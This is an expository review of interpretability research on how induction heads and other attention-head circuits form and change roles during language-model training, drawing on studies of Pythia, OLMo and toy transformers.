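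"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats its ablations as only suggestive for models with MLPs, because an MLP may combine the outputs of several heads, and removing heads one at a time can miss heads that do the same job. The paper does not ablate the large models. It estimates that the compute needed to test every head grows as the 1.33 power of model size, so a model ten times larger would need about 21 times as much.

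An outside replication tested how closely the heads follow the textbook rule. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports replacing the attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with idealized ones. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Matching on the last two tokens instead of one raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's usefulness unexplained even in these small models.

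### Three parts that have to work together

Checkpoints show which parts of a circuit exist at a given time, but not how one part affects the learning of another. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training instead, using a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they fixed some of the network's activations to the values a perfect version of one part would produce, and let the network learn the rest.

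Their model had two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input contained an image and its label, a second image and its label, and then a new image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the label for the new image. The labels changed from one input to the next, so memorizing them did not help.

With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model soon plateaued at 50% accuracy, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It had learned to choose one of the two labels in its context, but not which of them was correct. Then the loss dropped and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

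| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
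| The first layer and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth fall |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | A smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from the model learning three operations at once. The first layer has to bring information forward from the previous token, and the induction head has to match its query to the right key and then copy the label to the output. In most earlier work, researchers concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. The table isolates matching and copying, but the evidence for the first operation is less direct and comes from the drop being shorter when the researchers supplied it.

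Their explanation is that each part gets little training signal while the others don't work. In a toy version, the output is a product *abc*, and the rate at which *a* learns is proportional to *bc*. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *a* learns a hundred times more slowly than if both were 1.

The same kind of delay can also have different causes. When the researchers increased the number of image classes, the phase change came later because matching took longer to learn. When they increased the number of labels, it came later because copying took longer. The overall loss curve moved to the right both times, so they could not have identified which part was responsible from that curve alone.

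All eight heads in the second layer came to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Removing the strongest head lowered the score by about one percentage point, and removing any other head made almost no difference. With only the strongest head left on, the model still scored 98%, so the heads were largely redundant.

Singh and colleagues then trained the model with a single second-layer head, trying each in turn. Every head could learn the task alone, but more slowly, so the extra heads sped up learning but weren't necessary. The first layer had three previous-token heads, which had no fixed pairing with the induction heads.

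The experiments used a very small model and an artificial task. They also supplied a perfect part from the first step, whereas in normal training every part is imperfect for a long time. The results show which parts hold each other back, but not the order in which a language model learns them.

### Nineteen numbers, of which three matter

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar three-part division mathematically. Its model is a simplified two-layer transformer that stores each layer's output next to the earlier information instead of adding the two together. If each item is a vector of length *D*, the model has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 when *D* is 64.

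The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these conditions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large *D* is. The researchers describe each way with one number, which they call a pseudo-parameter, that sets the strength of a fixed pattern in the weight matrices.

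When they trained the model normally, the weights took on roughly this structure, and three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query to that item, and the third sends the label to the output. When they trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same curve and fell slightly sooner. The three numbers correspond closely to the parts that Singh and colleagues separated by clamping.

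With some further assumptions, they could also prove the order in which the three numbers pass one half:

1. **Output.** Untrained attention averages everything in the context. The average includes the right label, so passing it on is already better than nothing.
2. **Matching.** Each label's position picks up a faint trace of the item before it, even without trained attention. This gives the second layer something to match.
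3. **Attention to the previous item.** Once the other two work, a sharper first layer brings a large and immediate improvement.

The order may well be different in a language model. Attending to the previous token helps predict ordinary phrases, so it is useful to learn early, and Pythia-1B had learned it by step 512. The finding that three numbers suffice also comes from this task and architecture, so it doesn't show that large models learn induction in three dimensions.

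### Predicting when the heads form

Someone planning a training run would like to know when to save checkpoints. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch sizes and context lengths. They dated the induction heads by fitting connected straight lines to the highest prefix-matching score and taking the first bend, which marks the start of the rise. Their formula for the number of updates is

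updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* the number of tokens in a sequence. Multiplying by *B* · *C* gives the number of tokens:

tokens = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million parameters to the 7-billion-parameter Pythia. Model size was not a significant predictor. Repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds each gave similar token counts.

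| Change to training | Updates before heads form | Tokens before heads form |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context length | 35% fewer | 30% more |

The timing therefore depends on neither updates nor tokens alone.

The correlation makes the formula look more precise than it is, because batch size and context length help determine both the predicted and the observed token counts. These counts would still correlate strongly even if heads had formed after the same number of updates in every run. The more convincing result is that the number of updates fell with every increase in batch size, and with every increase in context length among the runs where heads formed.

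Applying the formula to other models is a harder test. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the predicted start is about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. That falls between the released checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, and well before Olsson and colleagues' general window, which begins at 2.5 billion tokens.

Olsson and colleagues' small models used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, which implies around 122 sequences per batch. The formula then gives about 0.36 billion tokens, but their phase change happened between 1 and 3 billion. Their contexts were four times longer than any used to measure the effect of context length, and the formula has no term for the learning rate, which was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. The formula is a sensible guide to when to start saving checkpoints frequently, as long as the researcher leaves a wide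 margin on both sides.

The effect of context length seems to contradict *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where training time grows with the square of the number of items in the context. Most of the difference comes from the tasks. In that work, each input has a single question at the end, so a longer input adds wrong answers to search through but no more predictions to learn from. A language model predicts every token, and a longer text has more repetition to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues make a similar argument about another study, in which longer contexts delayed learning on a recall task.

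### What the training text has to contain

A model will learn to copy only if copying helps. Aoyama and colleagues tested this with 60 models trained on artificial text, based on real statistics about which tokens follow which. They varied two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat a token from earlier in the text. Reliability is how often the repeated token has the same successor as before. From the results they estimated the reliability needed at each frequency:

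reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

If 10% of tokens are repeats, the same successor has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, it has to follow 89% of the time. This boundary is soft because it marks where the fitted prefix-matching score is 0.5. Heads did form when 10% of tokens were repeats and the same successor followed only 30% of the time.

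Reliability matters more than frequency for forming induction heads. Copying would be right for 9% of all tokens with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, or with the two values swapped, but heads formed only when reliability was 90%. This makes sense, because at 10% reliability a model that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten.

In natural text, the share of passages containing repeated pairs affected how steeply the prefix-matching score rose, but had no clear effect on when the rise started. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form.

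Making induction heads form earlier doesn't necessarily give a better model. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. The total amount of text was fixed, so the model received few updates with the largest batches.

### Do induction heads explain most in-context learning?

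A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both have in-context learning scores of about 0.4, though the larger model predicts better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The score subtracts the loss at the 50th token, so it leaves out whatever the large models have learned to do with a short context.

A constant score can also hide changes during training. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so the same gap of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve later and may depend on other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

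Their argument about large models relies partly on heads that do more than copy. They describe three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, all with high prefix-matching scores on random tokens. One copies repeated text. Another attends to the corresponding word in an earlier translation. The third handles lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On these lines, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type.

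These examples make it plausible that a head can match by meaning as well as by exact token. But the researchers picked the examples by hand and didn't measure how much the model depends on these heads. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head, so it is a marginal case under their definition.

They also argue that large and small models develop in similar ways, so the simplest assumption is that they share a mechanism. But induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models and mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models, which leaves many layers to process their output. Models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

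People often use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that a different set of heads does this. These are called function-vector heads because their outputs represent the task, such as naming a country's capital. The finding need not contradict the ablations in small models, which measured loss late in ordinary text, but it does count against using those ablations to explain how a model learns from examples.

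Copying can't be enough when the answer is missing from the prompt. Given "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →", a model has to work out the relation and supply "Tokyo" from its weights. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, built a small version of this problem. There were three tasks, each of which assigned different labels to the same items. The model saw four items with their labels and then had to label a new one. Its accuracy rose in three jumps:

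| Phase | Accuracy | What the two-layer model used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The new item only |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the prompt |
| 3 | 100% | Each item paired with its label |

In the first phase, the model could narrow an item's label to three possibilities but could not identify the task. The labels in the prompt can help identify it, even without the items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks and no repeated labels. Suppose the new item's label is 7 under one task and 12 under the other. If another item in the prompt already has the label 7, the answer must be 12, whichever item the 7 belongs to.

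The first layer of the final circuit joins each label to the item before it, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer uses these pairs to identify the task instead of copying a label. A head could therefore matter for learning from examples because it supplies these pairs, even without an induction head. With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly.

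In-context learning can also disappear. Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 study, also led by Singh, in which a model learned to use its context and then stopped as training continued. They suggest this may happen when a model can solve the task in more than one way, for instance by memorizing the answers in its weights. Their 2024 experiments don't test this explanation, because changing the labels with every input made memorization useless. Olsson and colleagues saw no such decline in ordinary text, where the in-context learning score stayed near 0.4. But that score averages over many kinds of prediction, so a model could stop using its context for some of them without the average changing much.

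## Heads that change role during training

The in-context learning score stays level after the phase change, but the same induction heads may not be responsible for it throughout. Researchers who have followed individual heads find that many lose their function or take on a new one, often while the model's performance barely changes.

### The same steps with different heads

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks: choosing "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They then tested the attention heads in each circuit for known functions. Two kinds of head matter most for the Mary and John task. A name-mover head attends to a name and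 copies it to the output. A copy-suppression head attends to a word that the model is already likely to repeat and lowers its logit.

These functions appeared at similar token counts in models of very different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads did not always keep their function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 (L4H6) began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the main successor head, meaning it raised the logit of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as L11H0 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

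To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished models do the name task:

1. Induction heads, along with duplicate-token heads in the larger models, detect that "John" has occurred before. (A duplicate-token head attends from a word to its earlier occurrence.)
2. Another group, called S-inhibition heads, brings this information to the end of the prompt.
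3. Name movers use the information to attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

They then measured how much of each step depends on the expected heads. Suppose that removing everything that feeds the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and removing only the S-inhibition heads' contribution lowers it by 1.2. The S-inhibition heads then account for 60% of that step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function.

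Tigges and colleagues chose the members of each group afresh at every checkpoint, so a swap between heads would not alter the shares. This is how an algorithm can stay the same while its heads change. But the result covers only one task, and the measurements begin only once every type of head is present in the circuit. The researchers also tested for the algorithm found at the end of training, so another mechanism could account for the remaining 30% to 50% of a step and appear and disappear undetected.

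Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits' members using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. Circuits in larger models were more stable by this measure, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Circuit size also sometimes fluctuated a lot with no clear pattern. Tigges and colleagues suspect that models somehow compensate when a head drops out, but they did not test how this works.

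### Agreement moves to another head

Yao and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in more detail, down to single MLP neurons, in ten training runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. All the models learned agreement by step 2,000, and their average preference for the right verb hardly changed afterwards.

| | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, median accuracy | 96.9% | 91.7% |
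| Pythia-410M, median agreement gap | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Pythia-1B, accuracy | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Pythia-1B, agreement gap | 3.21 | 3.48 |

The agreement gap is the average logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one. Accuracy fell slightly as training went on. In Pythia-1B, the late errors all come from sentences in which the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet".

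Meanwhile, fewer neurons came to control the choice. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject and counted how many it took to form a group that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The count usually fell after the models had learned the task and levelled off about halfway through training.

The decline was uneven. Pythia-1B needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Part of this variation may come from the method, because the researchers tested only groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and estimated the sizes in between. If the scores for groups of 16 and 64 are both close to 50%, a small error can change the estimate a lot. The group's membership changed less than its size. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the group at step 8,000, 20 of them were in it at step 50,000, and 18 were in it at the end of training.

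In two of the Pythia-410M runs, the count rose sharply late in training, at steps 83,000 and 123,000. Van der Wal and colleagues had singled out these two runs for spikes in their loss, and the rises happened at those spikes. A disturbance to training can therefore spread a computation over more neurons again.

The heads that carry the subject's number to the end of the phrase also changed. In Pythia-1B, L15H7 and L15H2 carried nearly all of this information at first. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head and remained so until the end of training, with L15H2 in a smaller role. Pythia-410M also relied on a few heads at a time, and none of the runs had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000.

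Yao and colleagues then examined what happened to the neurons when the leading head changed. They altered a neuron and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the test while holding the values that a particular head reads at their original level. Any effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the important neurons worked mainly through L15H7. Later they worked through a mix of routes, and by the end most worked through L13H7. The model therefore kept much of the computation at the subject and connected it to a different head.

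In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the main channel to head L13H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The other eight are at the end of the phrase, where some raise the logit of the right verb and others lower it. A single direction out of 256 in the head carries essentially all of the relevant information.

This small circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient, and it works nearly as well on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia. But it fails on prompts with an added adverb. Replacing all its activations with averages reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which still favours the right verb by about two to one. L15H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number, so the circuit is the main part of the mechanism but not all of it. The researchers picked some candidate neurons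 by hand, so someone following the same general approach might end up with a somewhat different set.

They suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then acts as a scaffold for a more specialized one. Their experiments show the two stages but do not test this explanation. One test would be to suppress the early heads during training and see whether L13H7 still takes on the task.

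### When copying makes the answer worse

Tigges and colleagues measured the name-task algorithm only after all its parts had formed. Dahiya and Blondin studied the period before that, when Pythia models usually choose the wrong name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chooses the correct name, "Mary", over "John" only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy later rises to nearly 100%.

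The model gets better at predicting text in general during this dip. Its loss on a fixed sample from its training collection falls from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. The dip is also in the model's preference for one name relative to the other. At step 2,000 the model gives "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on nearly all prompts its top choice is some other word.

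Dahiya and Blondin ran several checks to rule out the possibility that the dip was an accident of one model or one set of prompts. All nine additional Pythia-160M runs they tested had the dip, with minimum accuracies between 14.7% and 36.3%. It also appeared with new names and sentence templates, with 34 sentences written by hand, and with two-token names. When they chose the worst checkpoint with one set of names and measured it with another, they got the same checkpoint.

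#### Finding the position that matters

Researchers replaced the residual stream at one word with random vectors of the same length to find where the wrong preference comes from. The table gives the resulting change in the logit difference for "Mary" over "John".

| Word disrupted | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| First "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
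| "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The word after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Only the second "John" changes from harmful to helpful. The patch from a matching prompt again had almost the same effect as the random vectors, +0.953 at step 2,000 and −4.123 at the end of training.

The experiment shows where the information about which name is repeated is located, but many different mechanisms could produce this reversal. The prompts vary the order of the names, so the model needs the second "John" to identify the repeated name. With that position disrupted, the logit difference is +0.17 at step 2,000 and −0.34 at the end of training. Both are fairly close to zero, as expected if the model could no longer tell the two names apart. Removing the information helps a model that uses it to choose the wrong name and hurts one that uses it to choose the right name.

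#### The heads that promote the wrong name

Experiments on heads provide stronger evidence. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of Pythia-160M's 144 heads one at a time and selected the 21 whose replacement improved the answer. On new prompts, replacing the outputs of all 21 together with their averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference at step 2,000 by 0.804.

Because the group was chosen for being harmful, the researchers compared it with 200 control groups from the same layers, matched as closely as possible for how much they attend to the names and how strongly they affect the output. On another set of prompts, replacing the chosen group raised the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing a control group changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056.

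In the separately trained rerun of Pythia-160M, the chosen group improved the logit difference by 0.319 and the best control group by 0.316. The evidence for a distinct set of harmful heads is therefore much weaker in the rerun than in the released model.

These heads could lower the model's preference for "Mary" without copying anything. To test whether they copy the name they read, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John", so that these vectors contained the other name. In the released model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the other name rose by 2.3. The heads' output changed with the name they read, which is good evidence that they copy it.

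The researchers also tested two other explanations. If the model detected the repetition and boosted "John" in response, two mentions should raise the name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they raised it by about 1.05 less than that sum. A linear probe could detect at the second "John" that the name had occurred before, but subtracting the probe's direction made the answer worse. Subtracting four times that direction lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.0%.

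#### The head that lowers it later

In the fully trained Pythia-160M, replacing the output of head L8H9 with its average weakens the model's preference for the correct name more than doing the same to any other head. L8H9 attends from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, much like the copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues describe.

At step 2,000, L8H9 puts less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". By step 3,000, as accuracy recovers, it puts 85% there. Its direct effect on the logit of "John" goes from almost zero to −1.3 over the same 1,000 steps, and reaches −6.2 by the end of training.

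The change in attention doesn't prove that this head causes the recovery, so Dahiya and Blondin moved its final weights into the checkpoint where accuracy was lowest. They did the same with the corresponding heads in two larger models.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with the lowest accuracy | Step 2,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 1,000 |
| Accuracy there | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
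| Accuracy with the transplanted head | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference there | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference with the transplanted head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

For Pythia-160M, the last row is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35%. One head's weights are enough to turn a wrong preference into a right one on most prompts, so the rest of the early model already supplies much of what that head depends on. The remaining 65% must come from changes elsewhere. The finished models still choose the right name without the head 78% of the time in Pythia-160M, 90% in Pythia-410M and 99% in Pythia-1B.

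#### One head, two descriptions

The 21 copying heads in Pythia-160M include L4H6, which Tigges and colleagues identified as a name mover. The timing also matches, since they saw it start to move names after about 4 billion tokens and step 2,000 is at 4.2 billion. If both studies used the same version of the model, a researcher tracing the finished algorithm back through training would describe L4H6 as an early part of the solution, while someone testing its effect at step 2,000 would count it among the causes of the error.

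These descriptions are compatible. A head that copies names helps only if something directs it to the right name or suppresses the wrong one. Otherwise, it adds to the logit of a name that has already occurred twice. Dahiya and Blondin found that the copying heads, as a group, eventually became useful in the released model, so their effect on the task depended on which other components had formed. No such reversal happened in the separately trained run.

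L5H9, the main successor head in Tigges and colleagues' study, is also one of the strongest promoters of "John" at step 2,000. A label such as "successor head" describes how a head behaved on one test, and the head may do other things on other text.

It is unclear why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppressing a repeated name may become useful only once the model has a way of promoting it, or that the training text may determine the order. In ordinary prose, a name that has appeared twice is often likely to appear again, which would explain why the loss improves while performance on this task gets worse. Testing either idea would require changing the training data or interfering with copying during training.

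The dip also occurs in larger Pythia models, where accuracy at step 2,000 is 32.3% with 6.9 billion parameters and 42.0% with 12 billion. In two GPT-2 runs, the head that later suppresses the repeated name has almost no effect at step 1,500 and a large effect at the end of training. The researchers did not repeat the full set of experiments on copying heads for these models, so the detailed account applies only to the three Pythia sizes in the table.

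### Induction heads that become attention sinks

In the name task, a head's effect changes because other parts of the model develop, while other heads change what they attend to. Xu tracked induction heads and attention sinks in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using up to ten checkpoints per model. A head counted as an induction head if its selectivity, meaning its attention to the right token relative to other tokens, was at least 50. The threshold for an attention sink was 30.

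| First checkpoint with | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Sinks in 10% of heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sinks in 50% of heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

By the end of training, sinks made up 58% of heads in Pythia-1B, 81% in OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE. In all three models, they never appeared in the first two layers and tended to appear first in the middle of the network.

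Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks in the two OLMo-family models. That ratio depends on comparing when three induction heads have appeared with when half of all heads have become sinks. If the threshold for sinks were 10% of heads, the measured gap in OLMoE would be a factor of two, though the true gap could be larger because the model's induction heads were already present at the first public checkpoint. The firmer finding is that the number of sinks keeps growing long after the number of induction heads levels off, so the formation of induction heads and the spread of sinks are different events.

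In Pythia-1B, the study skipped from step 512 to step 3,000, which is why induction heads and sinks seem to begin together at 6 billion tokens. In a separate check of the selectivity threshold, Xu used step 1,000 and found a maximum induction selectivity of 125, so at least one head had passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens. Measuring sinks in the released checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 could show whether they first appeared later than induction heads.

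#### How much of the early circuit survives

Xu also rescreened every head at each checkpoint. The first group of induction heads to appear had a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 with the final group in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

With so few heads, a circuit that grew can have the same score as one that lost most of its original heads. OLMo 1B lost none of its first group and ended with three heads, so its score of 0.33 means that it began with one and gained two. In Pythia-1B, the reported counts imply five heads at first and three at the end, with two in common. That gives 2/6, also 0.33, but three of the original five dropped out.

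Some of the losses were too large to be small fluctuations around the threshold. OLMoE's two most selective induction heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1. In contrast, once a head had become an attention sink, it remained one at every later checkpoint in the study.

#### Whether the former induction heads still matter

A head can stop attending like an induction head and still help with induction. Xu therefore removed the former induction heads and measured accuracy on sequences of random tokens with one repeated pair.

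| Heads removed | What they became | Change in accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Three early induction heads in Pythia-1B | Attention sinks | +0.3 percentage points |
| L10H2 in OLMoE | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| L6H1 in OLMoE | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| L3H15 in OLMoE | Always a duplicate-token head | −3.2 |

Removing the three Pythia heads when they first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. By the end of training, the effect of removing them was indistinguishable from that of removing random heads in the same layers. The heads that became sinks seem to no longer be part of the circuit, while L6H1 still contributed after its induction pattern had disappeared. A drop of 3.1 points is large here because the finished models got only about 4% to 5% of these predictions right with all heads intact.

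Xu explains the result for L6H1 by treating duplicate detection as one step in induction. That doesn't quite fit the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, where the induction head does the matching itself and attends directly to the token after the earlier occurrence. It would fit an algorithm in which one head finds the earlier occurrence and a later head uses that position to attend to the next token. L3H15, which never passed the induction test, suggests that OLMoE may rely partly on this algorithm. A patching experiment that followed L3H15's output into later heads could test this.

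The evidence for heads moving into a supporting role comes from one model, and each model had only one training run. The low final accuracy also makes it hard to say that the ability stayed stable. Removing the early heads in Pythia-1B lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, so the model must have got at least 10.2% of the predictions right at that checkpoint, more than twice the final figure. Some of the turnover could therefore reflect a real decline on this artificial test, rather than the replacement of one set of heads by an equally effective one.

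### Factual recall uses more heads over time

Agreement and induction are single rules that a model can apply to many sentences, but a model continually encounters new facts to learn. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. They used about 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, plus the finished model at 2.7 trillion.

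The model learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. Accuracy reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for questions about places, and after 293 billion for people's names. By then the right name was usually among the model's ten most probable answers, and much of what the model still had to learn was to rank it first. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

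To find which heads were involved, the study traced each prediction backwards through the model and kept the connections that contributed more than a set amount. It then sorted the heads by which tokens they contributed to. General heads contribute to tokens throughout the sentence, relation heads to the answers for one kind of question, and answer-specific heads only to the answers for particular facts.

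| Type of head | At 20 billion tokens | In the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

General heads were the most stable. From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of them stayed general, while 48% of answer-specific heads kept their role and 29% became inactive. The MLPs changed much less, but Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be because they treated each MLP as a single unit. An MLP with thousands of neurons will contribute to almost everything, even if the neurons responsible keep changing.

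Some of the turnover in answer-specific heads may come from the measurement. If an answer is one token long, a head is either in the circuit for that answer or not, so a small change near the threshold can switch its label. Researchers could check for this by rewording the questions and classifying the heads again at the same checkpoint. If half of the answer-specific heads changed label, a similar change between checkpoints would be weak evidence that training had changed what the heads do.

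The paper also reports an overlap of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads in the finished model and those at the previous checkpoint. That checkpoint is at 838 billion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. The heads had another 1.9 trillion tokens in which to change, so the low overlap doesn't show rapid turnover at the end of training.

The growth from 113 to 423 heads may be compatible with the shrinking agreement circuit, because the two studies count different things. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that controls half of one behaviour, whereas Hakimi and colleagues counted every head whose contribution passed a threshold on any of the facts. A model could concentrate each computation in fewer components while using more components overall. Hakimi and colleagues also traced contributions without ablating heads, so their method can't show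 how many of the 423 heads the model needs.

### What a circuit in the final model leaves out

A description of the steps in a circuit is more likely to hold across checkpoints than a list of its heads. In Pythia-1B, for example, a head carries the subject's number to the end of the phrase at both step 2,000 and step 143,000, but L13H7 takes on that role only later. Tigges and colleagues say that analyses of finished models may apply to other stages of training. Their evidence supports this for descriptions of a circuit's steps, and only after the circuit has formed.

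The distinction matters when explaining how a model learned something. Suppose a researcher wants to find the training examples that taught Pythia-1B subject-verb agreement. Starting from the finished model, they would look for examples that strengthened L13H7. Those examples could explain why the model later relied on that head, but not how it first learned the task. Likewise, the finished Pythia-160M shows little sign that copying heads once made it choose the wrong name.

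These role changes also matter when developers continue to train a model. A monitoring tool that reads one head, or an edit that changes it, may stop working when another head becomes more important, even if the model's answers look the same. Developers would then need to search for the relevant heads again.

A head that seems to have lost its role may still be able to perform it. Removing the old head alone can't test this, because the new head may be enough by itself. For Pythia-1B, a researcher could instead remove the new head, L13H7, at the final checkpoint and measure whether the old head, L15H7, contributes more than it does in the intact model. If it does, the model has kept the early route through L15H7 as a backup. If removing both heads does no more damage than removing L13H7 alone, that route has probably gone.

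## Comparing representations from one checkpoint to the next

Two checkpoints can hold the same information even if different heads handle it. Comparing their vectors number by number won't reliably show this, because training can move information to a different direction. In the invented example below, each vector has two numbers, and each number is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular noun.

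| Prompt | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| The keys to the cabinet | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| The key to the cabinets | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

At checkpoint A, the first number in each vector describes the subject and the second describes the nearer noun. At checkpoint B, the order is reversed. The vectors contain the same information at both checkpoints, but the average cosine similarity between A's vectors and B's is 0.

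Within one training run, neighbouring checkpoints have related coordinates because each update changes the weights only slightly. Runs with different seeds have no such connection. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating a model's whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the 500th coordinate in one run to correspond to the 500th in another.

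### Training new probes and reusing old ones

A linear probe predicts "plural" when *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero, where *h* is the model's vector and the researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples. Researchers can train a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether any direction separates the labels, or reuse one probe at other checkpoints to test whether the same direction still does.

In the example, a probe trained at checkpoint A would read the first number. At checkpoint B that number describes the nearer noun, so the old probe would be right half the time, while a new probe trained at B would be right every time.

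| New probe at B | Probe from A, used at B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information is still in a similar direction |
| Accurate | Near chance | The information has moved, or all the activations have shifted |
| Near chance | Near chance | No single direction separates the labels |
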